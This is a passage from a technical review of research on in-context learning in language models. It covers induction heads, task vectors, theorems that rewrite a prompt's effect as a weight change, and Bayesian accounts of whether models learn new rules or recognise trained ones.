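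They also compared the constructed weights with real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also divides by the number of examples, so it fails when a prompt has no examples.

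These differences don't rule out the algorithm. Rotating all the activation vectors and adjusting the matrices to match removes the zeros without changing what the model computes. And a softmax already divides by a total that grows with the number of examples.

Shen and colleagues' argument from order is more direct. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages the losses, so the order of the examples makes no difference, but a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten orders. Its predictions varied more when the examples were reordered in the prompt than when they were reordered in training, even under two training methods that update the weights after each small batch. They found the same in GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

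Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it takes one example at a time, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. The small-batch tests by Shen and colleagues address this only in part, because they trained for up to 200 passes over the examples, and sensitivity to order fell as training went on. A model reads its prompt once, so a single pass would have been the closer comparison.

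Finally, Shen and colleagues directly compared prompting with fine-tuning on four tasks, using one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA-7B or only the value matrix of one layer, where an implicit model might be. Prompting was usually more accurate, and its advantage grew with more examples. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% accuracy on AGNews and 49% on SST-2. With 512 examples, it reached 69% and 75%, which they describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

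The ten tokens that the model considered most probable also differed between the two methods. This is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning runs with different learning rates and lengths also mostly shared few of these tokens, even though they all used gradient descent. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". They could not test every part of the model that might contain a smaller model.

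### Induction heads

Other researchers started from the pretrained models and looked for the parts that make examples useful. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies into each token information about the one before it. The induction head uses this information to find a token that followed A and copies that token to the output. The earlier head does much the same job as the first layer seemed to do in von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer regression model.

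Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th, in the geometric average. Induction heads formed in these models during the same period. Neither change took place in models with a single layer.

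Something else that forms at the same time could be responsible, so the researchers also experimented with changing the models. They altered the attention keys to let each include information from the previous token, which lets even a single layer continue patterns. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it earlier. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small trained models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not test this removal on their largest models.

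*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the test to language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to predict artificial sequences of tokens. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest lost most of its accuracy. Doing the same to an equal number of other heads made little difference.

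Literal copying can't explain the word puzzles, because "bridge" doesn't appear in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads also match patterns that are only similar, which would make the heads a kind of nearest-neighbour method. The researchers call their case for large models circumstantial.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Suppose a prompt reads "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether a model condenses such examples into a single vector that stands for "name the colour". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the activations at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the activations at the arrow in that layer with the saved ones. The saved vector couldn't contain the answer for corn, because "Corn"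 was not in the prompt that produced it.

They did this for 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The inserted vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of the full prompt. Without examples or a vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

The model might still prefer the examples if it could see them. To check, Hendel and colleagues left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another:

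| Examples in the prompt | Inserted vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next letter | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Give the last item of a list | Give the first item | 95% | 78% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | Add "-ing" to the verb | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly followed the vector and ignored the examples. Some of the vectors' content can also be read as words. When the researchers passed the French-to-English translation vector through LLaMA-13B's output stage, "English" was among the ten most probable words, although it was not in the prompt.

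*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that Eric Todd and colleagues independently found much the same thing in 2023 and called it a function vector. Adding such a vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reports that Todd's group traced these vectors to a small number of attention heads, which carry information about the task to where the model uses it.

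*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed when inserting it works nearly as well as the full prompt and better than no examples. How a model builds the vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples. The $w$ produced by a single gradient step from zero is also a weighted sum, of the inputs in the prompt, so finding a task vector doesn't rule out that the model built it with something like a gradient step.

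Pretraining doesn't always produce such vectors. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each, comparable to a landmark's country or year of construction. The model learned the facts but scored almost zero when a prompt listed subjects with the same type of attribute and left the last attribute blank. After the researchers fine-tuned it on such prompts for half the subjects, it could answer for the other half too, and its activations contained a vector for the type of attribute. So the model had learned the facts in pretraining, but it needed further training to work out from examples which fact to give.

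### Which heads matter

Induction heads and function vectors are rival explanations of how a model uses its examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in several language models. Rød and colleagues summarise the results as showing that, in larger models, in-context learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, and that induction heads may be an early stage in the development of function-vector heads.

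Yin and Steinhardt's result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much easier a text becomes to predict as it goes on. Names and phrases often recur in a long text, and copying them lowers the loss. Yin and Steinhardt used prompts with a few solved examples, where the answer to the last question usually hasn't appeared earlier. A model can use different heads for these two tasks, so an explanation of one kind of in-context learning may not cover the other.

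Models have also changed since these experiments. Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model Hendel and colleagues tested, and most of K3's layers use linear attention.

### Learning by other means

Simon, Mitchell and De Houwer all define learning without mentioning gradient descent, so a language model could learn from its prompt by some other procedure. The rebuttals still weaken the argument from the regression experiments, because nobody has shown that a pretrained language model's activations go through gradient steps.

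Hendel and colleagues propose a different reason to speak of learning. Let $T$ be the language model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the new question. Their experiments suggest that for simple tasks the model's answer is approximately

$$
T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))
$$

They call $\mathcal{A}$ the learning algorithm. It turns the examples into a task vector, which $f$ then uses to answer the question. This has the same form as ordinary machine learning, in which training produces parameters and the trained model applies them to new cases. In LLaMA-7B, the vector has 4,096 numbers. An operator can save the vector, delete the examples and the rest of the cache, and still get most of the examples' benefit later.

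Induction heads provide the clearest case of a model getting new information from its prompt. Olsson and colleagues identify them by testing the model on random sequences of tokens that repeat. Because each sequence is newly generated, the model can't have learned in training which token follows which, so it must get this from the context. It learns only those particular pairs, since the rule that patterns tend to repeat was already in its weights.

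With task vectors, by contrast, the examples determine which rule the model applies, but the English word for "bonjour" comes from the frozen weights. Capitals, plurals and translations are common in ordinary text, so the models that Hendel and colleagues tested had probably practised all these tasks in pretraining. The vectors may therefore select skills the models already had. Hendel and colleagues also acknowledge that a single vector may be too small for more complicated tasks, and they tested only answers of one token.

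## Can the effect of a prompt be rewritten as a change in the weights?

Hendel and colleagues replaced the examples in a prompt with a vector of activations. Dherin and colleagues at Google Research replaced them with a change in the weights. In *Learning without training* (revised June 2026), they prove that a transformer block gives the same output whether it reads a question after a prompt or reads the question alone with a small change to one of its weight matrices. If a prompt is equivalent to a weight change, the strict view seems to lose its basis for distinguishing the two.

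### The rank-one formula

The theorem is about the step from attention to the feed-forward network. Let $a$ be the attention output at the last token of the question when the model reads the question alone, and let $a_C$ be the output when it reads the prompt, or context, $C$ first. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix $W$, so it computes $Wa_C$ with the prompt and $Wa$ without it. The weight change that makes up for the missing prompt is

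$$
\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}
$$

Here $a_C - a$ is the shift that the prompt causes in the attention output, $a^T$ is $a$ written as a row, and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is its squared length. Because $a^T a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, the changed matrix gives

$$
(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = Wa_C
$$

The rest of the block then receives the same numbers as it would with the prompt, so its output is the same. This requires only that $a$ is not zero. The change has rank one, meaning it is the outer product of a column and a row.

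Suppose $W = [1, 2]$, and the attention output is $(1, 0)$ without the prompt and $(1, 1)$ with it. With the prompt, the block computes $1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 1 = 3$. Without the prompt, it would compute 1. The shift is $(0, 1)$, and $W$ times the shift is 2, so

$$
\Delta W = 2\cdot[1, 0] = [2, 0], \qquad W + \Delta W = [3, 2]
$$

Without the prompt, the changed matrix gives $3\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 0 = 3$, the same as the original matrix with the prompt. Other changes, such as adding $[2, 5]$, would also give 3, because the second entry of $a$ is zero. The formula gives the smallest change, measured by the sum of its squared entries. This change also keeps the matrix's output the same for any vector at right angles to $a$. For example, both matrices give 2 for $(0, 1)$.

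Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" because the computer never carries it out. The model runs with its ordinary weights and the prompt, and $\Delta W$ describes a different computation with the same result. The formula also works for part of a prompt, such as a single solved puzzle, if $a$ is the attention output with only that part removed.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the feed-forward network, and the block adds it back at the end. This requires a second correction, which adds the shift $a_C - a$ to the block's last bias, a constant vector among its weights. Dherin and colleagues compare this correction to task vectors, which also work by adding or replacing activations.

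### From one block to a language model

In a model with several blocks, each block needs its own weight change, and Dherin and colleagues compute these changes in order from the first block to the last. They checked the method on a 10-layer transformer trained to do linear regression in context on functions of two numbers. Across 100 test tasks, the blocks' outputs with the prompt matched their outputs with the changed weights and no prompt to about $10^{-6}$. Since the proof already guarantees agreement, the check mainly shows that rounding errors stay small.

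The first version of the theorem covered only the last token and the first block. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended it to every token position, to later blocks and to the standard arrangement of layer normalisation, an operation that rescales activations. They confirmed the result on five-block regression transformers. Each position in each block needs its own rank-one change, so each of their 51-token sequences required 255 changes.

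Unlike these small transformers, popular language models such as Gemma and Llama have no bias that could take the second correction. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other weights that can take it. In Gemma, these are the scaling factors that the block applies to the feed-forward network's output. In Llama and Falcon, another rank-one change, made to the feed-forward network's last weight matrix, can supply the correction. Their general theorem also covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. The theorem would fail for a block that normalises its output to a fixed length and has no trainable scale, but they know of no real model built that way.

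Goldwaser and colleagues tested the method on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Their program ran the model with the prompt, recorded the output of every layer, and then calculated weight changes that made each layer produce the same output without the prompt. It repeated this for every new token, and the changes also had to reproduce the effect of the tokens generated so far.

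With 32-bit numbers, the changed model without the prompt chose the same token as the original model at every step. With bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, it chose the same token only 87.5% of the time, because the method divides by numbers that can be very close to zero. A more stable version of the calculation restored full agreement. The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with an image in the prompt, and on Falcon.

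### Is the result trivial?

When a system multiplies its input by a fixed number, a change in the input has the same effect as some change in the number. For example, four apples at €1 each cost as much as two at €2 each, but buying four instead of two doesn't change the shop's price. The theorem extends this to vectors and matrices. The condition on the weight change, $\Delta W\,a = W(a_C - a)$, almost always has infinitely many solutions, because a matrix has more entries than a vector.

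The identity therefore holds for any prompt, including "hello", a list of wrong answers or a page of random letters. Dherin and colleagues point out that it also holds for any weights, even those of an untrained network. Such a network has an implicit weight change for every prompt but learns nothing from examples, so an implicit weight change can't be evidence that a model has learned.

The equivalence between a prompt and a weight change also isn't evidence about how the model works. Goldwaser and colleagues note that, in theory, changes to the last layer alone could absorb the whole prompt, although this causes numerical problems in practice. That doesn't show that the earlier layers make no use of the examples. Their program also has to run the model with the prompt before it can calculate the weight changes, so the changes depend on a result that the model has already produced without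 them. They state that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm when it runs.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the implicit changes as gradient descent. As the prompt grows one token at a time, each addition to $\Delta W$ is a gradient step on some loss, though that loss contains no correct answers. As with fast weights, any addition to a matrix can be described this way, and they concede that the form follows from algebra alone. They consider the structure of the steps more informative, since each step measures how much the new token shifts the attention output and is zero if the token causes no shift.

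For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, they show that the implicit change is one gradient step on the squared error of the examples. This special case is much like the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, and it shows only that such weights exist.

Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit weight changes with explicit fine-tuning to show that they are more than an algebraic way of rewriting the prompt's effect. For a one-layer transformer trained on regression, they calculated the implicit change as the number of examples in the prompt grew. Separately, they fine-tuned the same weight matrix on the same examples, one at a time. The error on new inputs fell similarly under both methods, and the two weight changes pointed in similar directions.

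The falling error adds little evidence, because the theorem guarantees that the changed model predicts exactly what the original model predicts with the prompt. It shows only that this transformer could learn regression in context, as it was trained to do. The similar directions are better evidence, since the theorem doesn't guarantee them. But they come from a single layer and functions of two numbers, and Dherin and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained model. A comparison of that kind weakened the case made by Dai and colleagues.

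The theorem does not depend on attention, and the identity still held when Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent one. With attention, each further example changed the implicit weights less than the one before, until the changes almost stopped, whereas the changes stayed large and erratic with the recurrent layer. They suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the implicit weights are calculated from the activations, so the result may only restate that the recurrent layer's activations did not settle.

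The theorem implies that someone who sees only the model's next-token probabilities can't tell whether an operator supplied a prompt or changed the weights. A defender of the strict view therefore can't argue that a prompt affects the output in a way that training never could. Anyone who wants to distinguish prompting from training has to do so on other grounds, such as where the change is stored or how long it lasts.

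### One change for every question

Fine-tuning changes the weights once for all questions, but the implicit change is different for each question because $a$ and $a_C$ both depend on the question. Suppose a second question in the example above has an attention output of $(2, 0)$ without the prompt and $(2, 1)$ with it. The correct result is 4, and the formula gives $\Delta W = [1, 0]$. The earlier change, $[2, 0]$, would give 6. No single change to $W$ is right for both questions, since the first entry of $\Delta W$ must be 2 for the first question and 1 for the second. Changing a bias as well would make it possible to fit both, but a prompt has to work with every question a user might ask.

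*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that turn a context $c$ into parameters $\theta(c)$ and then predict with $f(x;\theta(c))$, where $x$ is the new input. Fine-tuning on the examples in $c$ has this form. The theorem by Dherin and colleagues has the weaker form $f(x;\theta(c,x))$, in which the parameters may also depend on the input. This weaker form is easy to satisfy because a system that may choose new parameters for every input can give any output for any input. Yao and colleagues prove that explicit and implicit adaptation of parameters are equivalent in the stronger form, $f(x;\theta(c))$, but only for squared loss, linear prediction and fixed features, conditions that language models do not meet.

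A fixed change can still be approximately right. Dherin and colleagues fit one by least squares. They collect a set of sample questions, with attention outputs $a_i$ and shifts $\delta_i$, and look for the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$
\sum_i \lVert M a_i - W\delta_i\rVert^2
$$

For the two questions above, the smallest solution is $M = [1.2, 0]$, which gives 2.2 instead of 3 and 4.4 instead of 4. In a one-layer regression model, the researchers fitted such a "thought patch" to between 1 and 100 sample inputs and tested it on 100 others. With few samples, the patch worked much better on the inputs it was fitted to than on the test inputs. With more samples, this gap narrowed and the patched model's predictions approached those of the model with the full prompt.

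Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, extended the method to the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They fit a matrix and a vector for each layer, in small steps, using sample texts that follow an instruction. The vector is the average shift that the instruction causes. The table compares the original model, given the instruction in its prompt, to the patched model, which runs without the instruction.

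| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the fixed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Add numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall 8 new facts | 100% | 99% |
| Recall 32 new facts | 100% | 91% |

For arithmetic, ten sample texts were enough for the patch to match the prompt. The patch did less well with longer lists of new facts, which were artificial pairs that the model could not have known from training. It lost the most on the instruction to name a capital. The weaker result on facts may be because each fact matters only to its own question, but that would not explain the loss on capitals, since that instruction applies equally to every question, as the instruction to add numbers does. Recall of new facts also got much worse when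 the test questions used a different template from the sample texts, which Mazzawi and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

Unlike the implicit changes, a fitted patch actually changes the weights once the operator applies it. An exact implicit change exists for every prompt, but a good fixed patch exists only if one change can capture the prompt's effect on many questions. The patch's accuracy on unseen questions therefore provides information about the prompt and the model that the exact identity doesn't. However, fitting a patch is a form of training done after the model has read the prompt, and the results don't show that the model itself combined the examples into anything similar.

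### An exact conversion for linear attention

With linear attention, a fixed and exact conversion is possible. A linear attention head stores the prompt in its matrix $S$, which does not depend on the question. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, add a matrix $B$ of the same size to each head as an extra set of weights. For a query vector $q$, the simplest version computes

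$$
y = \Big(B + \sum_{j} v_j k_j^{T}\Big)\,q
$$

The sum now covers only the tokens after the prompt. If $B$ starts at zero, the conversion sets it to the $S$ that the head had built by the end of the prompt, and the operator can delete the prompt. For any later text, the model then produces the same output as it would have with the prompt, apart from rounding. Chen and colleagues call the proof trivial. In models that encode word positions by rotating keys and queries, the conversion must also rotate the stored matrix to account for the missing tokens.

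The head's existing weights can't do this in general. If the activations of all later tokens were zero, their keys and values would be zero whatever $W_K$ and $W_V$ were, so the sum could not contain the prompt's contribution. Chen and colleagues looked for special conditions under which the existing weights would suffice, and found no practical ones. Dherin and colleagues reply that the feed-forward weights can absorb a context exactly even where the attention weights can't. This is true, but it requires a new change to the weights for every question, which is not the kind of conversion Chen and colleagues wanted.

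Chen and colleagues tested the conversion on a 12-layer transformer with linear attention. It had to continue random sequences of upper- and lower-case letters. Within each sequence, five letters had fixed successors, but these changed from one sequence to the next, so the model could learn them only from its context. It predicted them correctly 99.95% of the time with the prompt and 2.23% without it, close to the 1.9% expected from guessing among 52 letters. After the conversion, it scored 99.95% without the prompt.

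In this experiment, information from the model's context ended up in its weights without a training step. By the strictest definition, the converted model has learned the pairs of letters, because its parameters have changed. But the model had already calculated the numbers in $B$ as activations while it read the prompt, and the conversion only moved them to where they outlast the session. A defender of the strict view can accept this and say that the move is what counts as learning, since a frozen model never makes it on its own. But that makes learning a matter of storage, since the model had already extracted the pairs from the text before the move.

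Ordinary transformers don't allow the same conversion, because softmax attention has no matrix $S$ of finite size. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Chen and colleagues approximated the softmax with a function that does have a finite matrix. Removing the prompt changed the model's output scores by 16.56% on average, and the conversion reduced this difference to 9.17%. In one example, the prompt was a sentence about where Bill Gates was born, and the model had to continue "He is the CEO of". Without the prompt, the original model named a cryptocurrency exchange, while the converted model named Microsoft but then wrongly called him a member of the Council of Economic Advisers.

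## Does the model learn a rule or choose among rules it was trained on?

Moving a prompt's effect into the weights preserves whatever the model got from the prompt but doesn't show what that was. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new rule from its examples or uses them to identify a rule it already has. Researchers call the first task learning and the second task recognition.

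### A prior from pretraining

The best-known argument for recognition comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), they were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They assume that every pretraining document follows a hidden pattern, or concept. Short biographies, for example, often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the first sentences. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model can use the same ability to infer the concept behind the examples and continue with "Polish".

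Bayes' rule gives the probability of each concept once the model has read the prompt, and the prediction is an average over concepts:

$$
p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)}{p(\text{prompt})}
$$

$$
p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})
$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, is how common the concept was in the pretraining documents. The likelihood, $p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)$, is how probable the prompt's text would be in a document with that concept. Multiplying the two and dividing by $p(\text{prompt})$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, $p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$. A frozen model can store information about concepts and their frequency only in its weights. The posterior changes with every prompt, so if the model represents it, it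 does so in its activations.

Suppose there are only two concepts. Biographies give the nationality first under one, which has a prior of 20%, and the occupation first under the other, which has a prior of 80%. If each example in the prompt is four times as probable under the nationality concept, that concept's posterior rises to 50% after one example, 80% after two and 94% after three.

A prompt made of examples differs from ordinary text, because real biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most probable answer still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. The proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the concept in the prompt occurred in pretraining. It describes what such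 a model would output but not how a transformer would compute it, so it is compatible with the idea that a transformer takes gradient steps.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts and trained small transformers and LSTMs on them. In one setting with 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy, a 16-layer transformer 85% and an LSTM 96%. The two transformers had the same loss on held-out pretraining text, so the theory, which considers only the pretraining distribution, doesn't explain why the larger one did better.

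Examples in the prompt did not help transformers trained on a single concept, or on random sequences with no concept. They also did not help models trained on five concepts when the prompt followed a different one. Those models could recognise a task from training but could not learn a new one. But training on only five concepts did little to encourage a more general ability.

### How many training tasks are enough?

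Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks, each of which was a linear function. Garg and colleagues had drawn a new function for every training prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead fixed a set of functions in advance, each defined by a list $w$ of eight random numbers, and reused them throughout training with new inputs and new noise. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million of these prompts, each with up to 16 examples, and then tested it on functions outside the set.

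They compared its predictions with those of two ideal estimators. One considers only the training functions $w^{(i)}$ and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

$$
\hat{w} = \sum_i p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)T}x_j\big)^2\Big)
$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers. No estimator can do better on the training functions. The other is ridge regression, which no estimator can beat on new functions:

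$$
\hat{w} = (X^TX + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^Ty
$$

Both follow Bayes' rule. They differ only in the prior, which for ridge regression is a normal distribution over every possible $w$.

Functions of one number show the difference clearly. Suppose a learner's prior contains only the slopes 1 and 3, the true slope is 1.8, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, as in the experiments. For simplicity, let every example be $x = 1$, $y = 1.8$. The error is 0.8 for slope 1 and 1.2 for slope 3, so after one example the formula gives slope 1 a weight of 83% and slope 3 a weight of 17%.

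| Examples | Estimate, prior of slopes 1 and 3 | Estimate, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

The learner with two slopes converges on the wrong answer, and more examples will never reduce its error of 0.8. Ridge regression keeps approaching 1.8.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the two-slope learner, doing as well as possible on functions from training and poorly on new ones. With more training functions, it began to do better on new ones than the estimator limited to the training set. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression on new functions, although it had trained on each training function about 3,900 times.

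Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training for longer on the same functions. With 16,384 functions or fewer, more training brought the model closer to the estimator that considers only those functions. With 32,768 or more, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorising the functions would have given a lower training loss.

Two results count against the explanation that the training functions had become so numerous that one of them was always close to the new one. First, an estimator that spread each training function over nearby functions, by the best possible amount, still did worse on new functions than the transformer. Second, the threshold only about doubled each time the length of $w$ doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number of functions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with that length.

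The threshold also depends on the model. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold.

So a transformer can fit new functions, as Garg's did, even if it was trained on a limited set. But the test functions were all linear and came from the same distribution as the training functions. The model had acquired a method for fitting linear functions during training, and only the eight numbers in $w$ were new.

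### In-context learning can fade

A model that has acquired a general method can lose it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each prompt had eight labelled images and a ninth to label, and the eight always included images of the same character as the ninth, with the right label. Because each character kept the same label throughout training, the model could also memorise the labels and ignore the examples. In the test, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each prompt, so memorised labels were useless.

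Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak. Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and penalizing large weights seemed to stop it.

After in-context learning declined, the two-layer transformers studied in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) still relied partly on the prompt. They needed the right label to appear somewhere in it, but it no longer mattered which image the label stood next to. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a prompt, a model followed the swap early in training but gave the label it had memorised later in training.

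The second-layer attention heads, which had been the induction heads, hardly changed during this transition and continued to copy a label from the prompt to the output. The change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped passing on information about the previous token. A head from a working induction circuit can therefore remain after the model has stopped learning new pairs from its prompt. In-context learning lasted when the examples included the same image the model had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character.

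Both studies used small models, and neither shows that released language models lose the ability. Greater variety also slowed the decline, and text is far more varied than a set of a few thousand characters.

### Why the general method comes first

If memorising gives a lower training loss, it is odd that a model would learn anything else first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They compare a memorising predictor, whose prior contains only the training tasks, with a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution that the tasks came from. Their formula gives the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after $N$ training steps:

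$$
\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K
$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta K$ is a penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every task. Early in training the penalty is larger than the first term, so the model generalises. The first term grows with $N$ and may eventually exceed the penalty, at which point the model memorises. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the switch to memorising comes later. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed to reach the switch, other things being equal.

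The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data of each predictor. They then fitted only three numbers, including $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, to the outputs of transformers from 11 training runs. The formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions for linear regression, and it also fitted two other kinds of task well. Models with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty.

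Wurgaft and colleagues dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' conclusions. In their own experiments, even models trained on many tasks slowly moved towards memorising. The threshold may therefore depend partly on how long the researchers trained the models. But under the formula, the change can also take arbitrarily long when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

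### Two mechanisms in one small transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the parts of the network that carry out each strategy. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. For each sequence, a table of probabilities sets how likely each symbol is to follow each other symbol. They used a fixed set of tables for training.

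A model can predict the next symbol by identifying which table produced the sequence and using the copy stored in its weights. It can also ignore the stored tables and count which symbols have followed the current one so far. The researchers found a different circuit for each strategy. To count, the model uses an induction head. To identify the table, it turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector, averages these vectors over the sequence and uses the average to retrieve the stored copy.

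This average is a task vector. When the researchers took it from a sequence generated by one table and inserted it while the model read a sequence generated by another, the model predicted according to the first table. Recognition needs a shorter sequence than counting to predict well, but it fails on tables that were not in the training set.

| Number of training tables | What the model does as training goes on |
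|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognises stored tables |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts, then switches to recognising stored tables |
| Above about 7,000 | Probably continues to count |

Gibson and colleagues describe the switch in the middle range as a form of overfitting. The upper boundary is estimated from how quickly the switch slows as the number of tables grows. The lower boundary depends on which circuit forms faster. Slowing the training of the induction circuit roughly doubled the lower boundary, and giving the model the table's identity, which makes memorising easier, raised it about tenfold.

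Two models can therefore improve as they read by different mechanisms, and only testing them on new tables or examining their internals can tell them apart. Gibson and colleagues show that the circuit that produces a task vector can also generalise in some architectures, so finding task vectors in language models doesn't by itself prove that those models only select stored skills.

### Testing whether language models are Bayesian

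The small transformers match ideal Bayesian estimators closely. For language models, nobody can write down the prior, but Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a test that doesn't require it. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions must have the martingale property:

$$
p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \quad \text{for every } k > 0
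$$

Suppose a learner starts out treating every bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees 35 heads in 50 flips. It gives heads a probability of 36/52, or 69.2%, on the next flip. If it makes up a 51st flip using this probability, its next prediction will be 69.8% if the flip is heads and 67.9% if it is tails. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is still 69.2%. On average, data that a learner makes up should not change its predictions.

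Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models the results of 50 simulated coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Over 100 flips, the models left the range more often. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the behavior expected of a Bayesian learner, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did so on a medical task written in words. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but note that they used only small artificial datasets.

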